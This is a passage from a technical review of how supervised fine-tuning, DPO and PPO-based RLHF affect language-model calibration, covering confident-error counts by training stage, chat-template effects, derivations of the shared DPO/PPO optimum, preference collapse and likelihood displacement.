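Vicuna, the model that seems to come out best, is labeled as RLHF but is an SFT model. Its developers' model card, LMSYS's *vicuna 7b v1.5*, describes it as Llama 2 "with supervised instruction fine-tuning" on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared online. The appendix by Xiao and colleagues describes the training data in the same way. The paper therefore has no RLHF case.

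Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favors the majority-preferred answer far more strongly than people do. Vicuna had no preference training, so its ECE of 0.14 must have another cause. Its ECE is lower than the other models', which would fit the idea that preference training adds to overconfidence, but Vicuna is also built on an older base model and is almost 20 points less accurate than the others on the mixed test.

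The label on the Tulu model is doubtful too. Xiao and colleagues link to a checkpoint that *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists as the final release in its family, which went through a round of reinforcement learning after DPO. If they tested that checkpoint, its ECE reflects both methods. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) repeats the RLHF label for Vicuna and the link for Tulu, so its agreement with the earlier paper isn't independent confirmation.

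Two other things make the table an unreliable guide to how much harm DPO usually does. Xiao and colleagues chose these models partly because they were poorly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. The order of the models depends on the number of bins. With 14 bins instead of 10, OLMo's ECE on the mixed test falls to 0.1370, just below Vicuna's 0.1418.

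A before-and-after comparison would be more useful. The paper charts the Tulu model's ECE at the pretrained, SFT and DPO stages, but its tables give figures only for the DPO stage.

### Confident errors at each stage of training

Huang and colleagues studied a single model family in the most detail. They tested four checkpoints of Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model, and the final model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Like the GRPO training described earlier, RLVR rewards answers that pass a program's correctness check, so it isn't PPO-based RLHF.

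Each checkpoint answered 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$\bar p=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t$. Huang and colleagues counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

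| Stage | Errors at 0.95 or above | Added by this stage | Share of the total rise | Correct answers at 0.95 or above | Error rate at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | – | – | about 1,450 | 4.2% |
| SFT | 258 | 195 | 25% | about 2,950 | 8.0% |
| DPO | 621 | 363 | 46% | about 4,740 | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 852 | 231 | 29% | about 5,480 | 13.5% |

DPO accounts for almost half of the rise in confident errors. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a loss that sets no limit on the preference margin. But the number of confident correct answers rose too. A model that gives high confidence more often will make more confident errors even if its confidence is as reliable as before.

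The error rate in the last column allows for this. If a model is well calibrated, at most 5% of its answers in this range should be wrong. Only the base model meets that standard. SFT raised the error rate by 3.9 points, DPO by 3.5 and RLVR by 1.9, so by this measure SFT worsened calibration about as much as DPO.

The probabilities for the first token of the answer also became more concentrated at every stage. Their entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell by 0.81 during SFT, 0.67 during DPO and 0.21 during RLVR. In the base model, the most probable token was typically about 3.5 times as probable as the second most probable. This ratio rose to 4.3 after SFT, 5.9 after DPO and 7.6 after RLVR.

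These shares can't be used to rank the methods, because RLVR started from a model that DPO had already made more confident, and the stages used different data and different amounts of training. The stage-by-stage results also don't include overall accuracy or ECE, so we can learn little from them about answers with confidence below 0.95.

The paper gives three different counts of the base model's confident errors: 63 here, 38 in its main comparison and 23 in a breakdown by dataset. Replacing 63 with 23 would raise SFT's share of the increase from 25% to 28% and lower DPO's from 46% to 44%, so the division between stages would hardly change. The size of the overall increase is much less certain, since the final model has about 14 times as many confident errors as the base model by one count and 37 times as many by another.

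Huang and colleagues also tested a family of models built on Mistral-7B and got very different results. The base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT model 13 and the DPO model 655. At face value, SFT nearly eliminated confident errors, and DPO then increased them about 50-fold.

Much of this comes from answer length. Wrong answers averaged about 3 tokens in the base model, 13 after SFT and 41 after DPO. A full-sentence answer can be worded in many ways, so some tokens get a low probability even when the model puts most of its probability on one fact. These tokens pull the geometric mean of the token probabilities below the 0.95 threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, more than the base model's 1,341.

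The DPO model gave the longest answers and still made the most confident errors, so this effect can't explain its rise. But in a 41-token answer, the name or date that makes it wrong may take up only a few tokens. The mean then mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, and DPO may have made the wording more predictable without increasing the model's confidence in its factual claims.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* avoids this problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning and using the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Its Mistral-7B results, described earlier, also suggest that DPO rather than SFT made calibration worse. DPO therefore seems to have harmed calibration in both model families, while the effect of SFT depended on the training recipe.

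### How much the chat format adds

Comparing a base model with an assistant usually changes the prompt as well as the model. The base model gets plain text, while the assistant gets a chat template, which uses markers to divide the text into user and assistant turns. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of changing the prompt from that of changing the model in six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

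On MMLU, average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.220 with it, so post-training accounts for about five-sixths of the rise. The increase from post-training ranged from 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 32 points in Gemma 3 4B. Because the study treats everything after pretraining as one step, its results don't show how much of the increase came from SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

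Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on their factual questions, again counting errors with a confidence of at least 0.95.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that changes to the models' weights explain most of the increase, but their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, where just 51% of the increase remains without the template. The figure is 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B. These percentages may understate the effect of training. The base models' prompt contained two worked examples and an instruction to be concise, but the plain prompt for the post-trained models had neither. The post-trained models may therefore have given longer answers, which could have lowered their measured confidence.

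Some of the jump from base to SFT in the Tulu results may therefore come from the prompt. This is less of a concern for the step from SFT to DPO, because both checkpoints are chat models and can take the same prompt.

A model's confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was in it. Average self-evaluation confidence was 15.8 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn. When the model chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", the difference was 26.8 points.

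The authors call this an "ownership bias", although the model did not choose the answers in the MMLU experiment. They inserted each of the four options separately, so the difference comes from how they presented the answer. Because only one option is correct, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's.

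Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered average ECE for self-evaluation from 0.288 to 0.190, about halfway back to the base models' 0.096. That drop is more than twice the largest ECE gap between DPO and a reinforcement learning method in the side-by-side comparisons above. Changing the prompt between checkpoints could therefore easily produce a difference that looks like an effect of training.

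### Recognizing wrong answers after DPO

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) tested whether DPO changes how often a model recognizes its own errors. They used DPO to train two copies of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. One copy learned to prefer correct solutions to math problems, and the other learned to prefer correct verdicts on proposed answers.

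Each model then solved problems from GSM8K. A second prompt presented the model's answer as a "candidate answer" and asked for a verdict of PASS or FAIL. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) |
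| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

Both DPO models flagged a much smaller share of their errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Both changes would occur if a model had simply become less likely to answer FAIL. With PASS counted as high confidence and FAIL as low, AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.67 after DPO on solutions and to 0.71 after DPO on verdicts.

The two models differ in how often their FAIL verdicts are correct. Before DPO, 51% were correct. After DPO on verdicts, 68% were correct, which suggests the model had become more cautious about rejecting answers. After DPO on solutions, 40% were correct, which looks more like the model had become less able to recognize errors.

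Higher accuracy explains only part of that loss. If DPO on solutions had corrected 12 errors that the original model flagged and changed nothing else, the model would still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47 errors, or 60%, compared with the 45% it actually flagged.

The samples are small, however, so the standard error of each drop is about 10 points, and the true drops could be anywhere from a few points to around 40. The experiment also didn't include a copy of the model trained with SFT on the same correct solutions, so it can't show whether the drops came from the preference pairs or from further training in general.

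DPO may also make errors harder for others to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three other language models judge answers from successive checkpoints of Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, with and without the accompanying explanations. When the judges saw explanations for wrong GSM8K answers from Tulu that they had accepted without one, they rejected 72% of the answers from the SFT checkpoint but only 60% of those from the DPO checkpoint.

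Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes explanations more fluent and so removes clues that something is wrong. The evidence is limited because they used only 200 questions per benchmark and few of the answers fall into this group. But it lends some support to the possibility, raised earlier, that DPO's errors were harder to detect with the verifier Abas and colleagues used.

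## Should DPO and PPO give the same confidence in theory?

Under ideal conditions, DPO and PPO-based RLHF would produce the same model, with the same calibration, because they share an optimum. At the usual settings, that optimum is far more confident than people's preferences justify. Real training also departs from the ideal conditions, in ways that could make DPO more overconfident than PPO or just less predictable.

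### The shared optimum

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose we know the reward of every response. The RLHF objective is then an average over responses from the model $\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization with the same solution. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

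$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution yet, because its values don't sum to 1 over all responses. Call their sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

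Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible text. PPO avoids the problem by sampling responses and improving the model gradually. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

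$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big)$$

The right-hand side contains only the difference between two implicit rewards. The DPO loss comes from replacing $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and choosing the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable.

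To reach the same distribution, DPO and PPO need the same preferences, reference model and beta. The data must cover all the relevant prompts and responses, the reference model must give every response some probability, and both methods must reach their optimum. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two optima coincide even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. In that case, both methods inherit the same error.

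If DPO and PPO produced identical distributions, their answer-token, self-evaluation and verbalized confidence would also be identical. But the coverage condition is hard to meet here, because the prompts that researchers use to test calibration are rarely in the preference data. The derivation treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't show how either method affects answers to multiple-choice exam questions when all the training pairs are chat responses.

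### How a 60% preference becomes 98% confidence

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. The optimum then gives A and B probabilities in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives the two equal probability and beta is 1, the ratio is 1.5 and A gets 60%. If beta is 0.1, the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and A gets 98.3%. The table gives A's probability for other preferences and values of beta, again assuming equal reference probabilities.

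| Beta | 51% of people prefer A | 60% prefer A | 70% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 52.0% | 69.2% | 84.5% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 98.3% | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | 69.0% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

This sharpening comes from the objective, not from a failure of optimization. The objective rewards the model for producing the response that people like better, and a small beta puts only a small penalty on producing that response nearly every time. DPO's implicit rewards still match people's preferences at this optimum. In the 60% example, the reward margin is 0.405 and $\sigma(0.405)$ is 0.6, so the same model can predict preferences accurately while it writes A 98% of the time.

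The exponent also magnifies errors in the estimated reward. If people are evenly split between two responses but a limited dataset suggests a reward gap of 0.2, a beta of 0.1 turns the even split into an 88% probability for one response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLHF and DPO both treat the estimated reward as exact. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example in which DPO puts far too much probability on a wrong choice whenever beta is at most $1/(2\log n)$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. With 60,000 pairs, the limit is about 0.045, close to the 0.05 that Xie and colleagues used. The example is artificial, but the error comes from the estimated reward and a small beta, so switching from DPO to an exactly optimized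 RLHF wouldn't remove it.

### Preference collapse and matching regularization

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. One of the two sources they identify is a small beta. They note that at a beta of 0.1, a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%, though by the formula a preference above about 61% is enough.

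The other source is the reference model, which can distort preferences even when beta is 1. If it assigns 80% to A and 20% to B, a 60% preference for A becomes 86%. If it assigns 20% to A and 80% to B, the same preference becomes 27%, so the trained model produces B more often even though most people prefer A.

This bias is severe for full-length responses. Suppose B is 50 tokens longer than A, and the reference model gives each extra token a probability of 0.5. If the two are otherwise equally probable, B is $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times less probable. At a beta of 1, B would need a reward advantage of nearly 35 to make up for this, which is more than any realistic preference would imply. At a beta of 0.1, an advantage of 3.5 would be enough, which corresponds to a preference of about 97%. Lowering beta therefore weakens the reference model's bias but strengthens the sharpening.

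Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one response in the pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest response length as a likely cause but don't claim to have established it.

Their remedy, preference matching regularization, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely:

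$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy of the model's responses. Repeating the derivation above without the reference model and with a beta of 1 gives an optimum proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The ratio of any two responses' probabilities then equals the ratio in which people prefer them, so a response preferred 60% of the time gets 60% of the pair's combined probability. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other regularizer achieves this, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum.

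The method produced nonsense when applied directly, because the entropy bonus encourages the model to spread probability over all sequences of tokens, and most of them are meaningless. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity (the inverse of the typical token probability, so lower is better) was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigns reasonably high probability, and keep a KL penalty for the rest.

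Xiao and colleagues measured how far each trained model's pairwise preferences diverged from the reward model's. With a beta of 1, the modified method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The experiment can show bias from the reference model, but it can't test whether a small beta sharpens preferences, because they also divided the target rewards by beta, which made the target sharper along with the model. So the lower divergence of standard RLHF on Llama-2-7B at smaller betas (1.98 at 0.5 and 1.53 at 0.1) isn't evidence against the idea that a small beta distorts preferences.

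All these runs used PPO. The argument about the optimum applies equally to DPO, but the paper leaves a DPO version of the remedy to future work.

### From preferences to multiple-choice answers

Matching people's preferences is not the same as being calibrated. Rafailov and colleagues say a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues likewise want models to match people's preferences only on questions with no single correct answer.

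Sharpening harms calibration when it raises confidence without raising accuracy. Suppose an SFT model gives 70% to its preferred option on a set of two-option questions and is right 70% of the time. The annotators know no more than the model, and their preferences split 70 to 30 the same way. At the optimum, the model's odds for its preferred option are $(7/3)^{1+1/\beta}$. With a beta of 1, confidence rises to 84%, because the objective counts the same evidence twice. With a beta of 0.1, it exceeds 99.9%. Accuracy stays at 70% in both cases. If the annotators knew the answers, accuracy would rise along with confidence, and the harm to calibration could be small.

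The 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues argues that collapse causes the overconfidence seen in released models. In its account, training on a pair makes the model favor the chosen response more strongly than people do, and this tendency carries over to pairs outside the training data. On a multiple-choice question, the model therefore strongly favors one of the four letters, whether or not that letter is correct.

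The last two steps are plausible but don't follow from the theory. If training produces no reward difference between the answer letters on an exam question, the optimum keeps the reference model's probabilities for them, however small beta is. Overconfidence appears only if training on chat responses creates such a difference, which depends on how the network generalizes. The length effect that causes much of the collapse between long responses also can't occur between single letters.

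In the two-option example, sharpening raises every confidence but keeps the answers in the same order, so ECE should rise while accuracy and AUROC stay the same. On BoolQ, however, AUROC fell and accuracy rose after DPO, so something besides uniform sharpening must have happened.

A better test would be to train one SFT model at several values of beta, then measure how much stronger each version's preferences between responses are than people's and how overconfident each version is on exam questions. If collapse is the cause, the two should rise together. The Pythia experiment in *Beyond Reverse KL* varied beta but didn't test factual questions.

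### Pairs with a single label

The proof that the methods share an optimum requires finite rewards, and ordinary preference data can violate this condition. Many datasets record only one judgement per pair. Even if 80% of people would choose A, a single label puts the observed preference at either 100% or 0%. With three independent labels, all three would favor A about half the time.

Labelers often disagree in practice. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier studies with trained labelers. If opinion on every pair split roughly 75 to 25, two people would disagree about 37% of the time. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticizes DPO and similar methods for treating such preference labels as certain.

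When a pair has only one label, DPO's loss on it is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the preference margin. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling without ever reaching zero, so the best margin is infinite. Beta determines how much the probabilities must change to produce a given margin, but no value of beta makes the best margin finite. Azar and colleagues conclude that the optimal model gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however strong the regularization is meant to be.

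They showed this with three possible responses, comparing each pair once. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A at every beta they tried. IPO, which they designed to aim for a finite margin, stayed closer to the reference model when regularization was strong.

In principle RLHF has the same flaw, because a reward model that fits single labels perfectly also needs infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularize reward models, so the models never fit the labels perfectly. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still has some effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also argues that removing the reward model removes a source of regularization, so DPO can converge to deterministic choices.

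A finite reward gap can still make the optimal PPO policy extremely confident. Suppose the reward model stops at a gap of 2 between two responses, which corresponds to an 88% preference. If beta is 0.1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy favors the better one by $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million to one. Keeping that response's probability below 90% would require a reward gap below 0.22. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so PPO and DPO runs with the same nominal beta may not be equally regularized. An underfitted reward model can therefore limit PPO's confidence only if its rewards are small compared with beta, or if PPO also stops well short of its optimum.

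DPO may not get near its infinite optimum either. In Rafailov and colleagues' gradient formula, each pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so progress slows sharply. A language model also uses the same parameters for every pair. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, the model can't easily raise all their margins unless it memorizes them individually.

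Under this argument, repeated training on the same pairs should keep raising DPO's confidence and make beta matter less and less, while PPO's confidence should level off once the policy reaches the optimum for its fixed reward model. The gap should be widest on pairs with a mistaken label, where DPO would become nearly certain of the wrong answer. In the Pythia experiment, beta still made a clear difference, so those DPO runs had probably not reached the point where it stops mattering.

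### Responses outside the data

DPO's loss contains only the responses in its dataset. If the data compare A with B, the loss depends on the ratio between their probabilities and does not directly depend on C's probability. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the solutions that minimize the DPO loss.

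Their proof uses three responses. The reference model gives A and B 50% each and C nothing, and the only training pair prefers A to B. With $a$ and $b$ as the trained model's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

This reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero. A model that gives A 10% and C 90% therefore minimizes the DPO loss as well as one that always chooses A. PPO can't produce that model, because its optimum multiplies C's reference probability of zero by a finite number, so C stays at zero.

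A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so this example violates one of the conditions for a shared optimum. But the same problem can occur without a zero probability. Azar and colleagues describe a similar case for IPO in which the reference model treats three responses equally and the data include only two. Infinitely many models then minimize the loss, because it fixes only the ratio between those two. The same is true of DPO. If A is preferred to B 60% of the time and beta is 0.1, A must be 58 times as probable as B, but together they could have almost all the probability or almost none. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out more generally that the IPO and DPO losses control the ratio within a pair but not each response's distance from the reference model.

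Xu and colleagues tested whether training actually ends at a bad solution, using small neural networks with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that was missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO still learned the best policy. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which PPO applies to the responses it samples, including those outside the preference data.

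That protection is also limited, because at a beta of 0.1, giving an unseen response 0.5 too much reward multiplies its probability by $e^5$, or about 150, before rescaling. Barla and colleagues note that methods without a correction for uncertain rewards, including standard RLHF and DPO, have guarantees only if the data cover the responses of every model that training might produce. PPO's advantage is that a given reward model and reference model determine a single optimum, even for unseen responses, whereas DPO's outcome for those responses depends on how the network generalizes from the preference pairs.

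This freedom is more likely to cause unpredictable calibration errors than a general rise in confidence. Moving probability to an unseen wrong answer could produce a confident mistake, while spreading it over many unseen answers would lower confidence. Some of these shifts might not show up in tests. If probability moves from the answer letters A, B, C and D to other tokens, dividing by the four letters' total hides the change. The same freedom allows likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable even as its margin over the rejected response grows.

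### Runs that stop before the optimum

PPO can also fall short of the shared optimum because reinforcement learning is hard to optimize. Rafailov and colleagues had earlier found the same DPO advantage on film reviews that *Beyond Reverse KL* reports. In their experiment, DPO gained more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

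The exact optimum earns the most reward possible at a given divergence from the reference model, so PPO must have fallen short of it. If calibration damage grows with that divergence, PPO would damage calibration more than DPO at equal reward, the opposite of what the argument about single labels predicts. Which effect is larger would depend on the reward model, the number of passes through the data and when each run stops.

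## Does DPO push probability toward the chosen response?

DPO does not reliably push probability toward the chosen response. In many runs the chosen response becomes less probable, and the margin grows only because the rejected response loses probability faster. DPO can still make a model overconfident, because the lost probability shifts to other responses, which may include an answer the model already favored, whether or not it is correct.

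Xie and colleagues state the explanation under test most directly. They argue that DPO's loss depends only on how much the chosen response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, so a model must become overconfident in the chosen outputs to predict preferences accurately. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can lower the loss just as much by making the rejected response less probable.

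Raising the probability of the chosen response wouldn't be enough to cause overconfidence. If the chosen answer is right, giving it more probability is an improvement. Training does harm if it also raises confidence on other questions where the model's top answer is wrong. The explanation therefore needs evidence that chosen responses gain probability and that this gain extends to wrong answers on other questions.

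### What the DPO gradient does

Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the DPO loss, which is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the preference margin. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so one term pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the other pushes the rejected response's down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows and is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin.

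Rafailov and colleagues describe the effect as raising the likelihood of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. That is an accurate description of each term alone, but both terms act on the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

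The first term in the brackets is the intended gain, and the second is a side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability. If the two gradients point in similar directions and $g_l$ is longer, the second term outweighs the first and the chosen response loses probability. The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to $\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative.

The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less probable. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is 2 if the chosen log-probability rises by 10 and the rejected one falls by 10, but also if the chosen one falls by 5 and the rejected one by 25. The loss is the same in both cases, though in the second the chosen response becomes about 150 times less probable.

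The two pushes also fade differently. A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to 1, which gives the probabilities. The upward push on a chosen token's logit and the downward push on a rejected token's logit are each proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's probability. The upward push therefore shrinks to zero as the chosen token's probability approaches 1, while the downward push is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable. SFT has often made the chosen wording probable before DPO begins. The upward push then starts out weak and the downward push strong, and only the shrinking weight $\sigma(-m)$ eventually reduces both.

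### When chosen responses lose probability

*MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, credits *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) and a 2024 paper by Tajwar and colleagues with showing that the expected DPO gradient often lowers the chosen response's log-probability. Pal and colleagues linked the fall to pairs that differ in only a few tokens. In such pairs, the downward push on the rejected response offsets most of the upward push on the chosen one. Before the first difference, both responses contain the same tokens after the same text, so the two terms of the gradient cancel exactly. After it, DPO raises and lowers the probability of nearly identical wording in nearly identical contexts.

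Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that we should expect the chosen response's probability to fall. They trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts. When SFT came before DPO, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both declined while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the implicit rewards showed little trend, and those of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

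Their argument rests on an identity. Averaging the implicit reward over responses that the reference model would write gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

which is negative as soon as the two models differ. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses, which makes those responses typical of the reference model's own writing. Their average implicit reward then has to fall as well.

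The identity concerns an average, so individual chosen responses can still gain probability. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each, and DPO moves them to 90% and 10%. The average log ratio is −0.51 even though the first response gained, because the second fell by a larger factor. The log probability of chosen responses must fall on average only if they are a fair sample of what the reference model writes, and after a short SFT stage they may not be.

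A large fall in the probability of a whole response can come from a small fall for each token. If a 200-token response ends training with an implicit reward of −1 at a beta of 0.1, it has become about 22,000 times less probable, but its typical token has become only about 5% less probable. So a fall in the chosen response's probability doesn't mean that the model has become uncertain about each token.

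*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a widely used recipe, which runs DPO on Zephyr-7B-SFT, a supervised version of Mistral-7B, with the public preference dataset UltraFeedback. The chosen responses' implicit reward fell below zero while the margin kept growing. The paper's own method adds a penalty that pulls the chosen response's log ratio toward $1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected one's toward $-1/(2\beta)$, and it kept the chosen reward positive. "Cal" refers to calibrating the scale of these rewards, not confidence in answers.

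### Similar pairs and opposite answers

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" and studied its simplest case. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with one token to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the chosen token's average probability at the start of DPO and after its largest drop during training.

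| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

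Most of the drop from 0.99 to 0.03 may come from a change in spelling. The tokens that gained most were "yes" and versions of "Yes" with a space in front, so the model still agreed with the statement. Measuring the probability of only one spelling would show a loss of confidence that hadn't happened. But when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, probability moved to the opposite answer.

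Razin and colleagues explain this by how models represent tokens. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. As a simplification, suppose Yes, No and Never lie on a line at +1, −1 and −2, and the internal state is a single number that multiplies these positions. To favor No over Never, training has to raise the state. Raising it by one unit changes the three logits by +1, −1 and −2. The logit of No increases relative to that of Never, as the loss requires, but the logit of Yes increases relative to both.

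For longer responses they derive a similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

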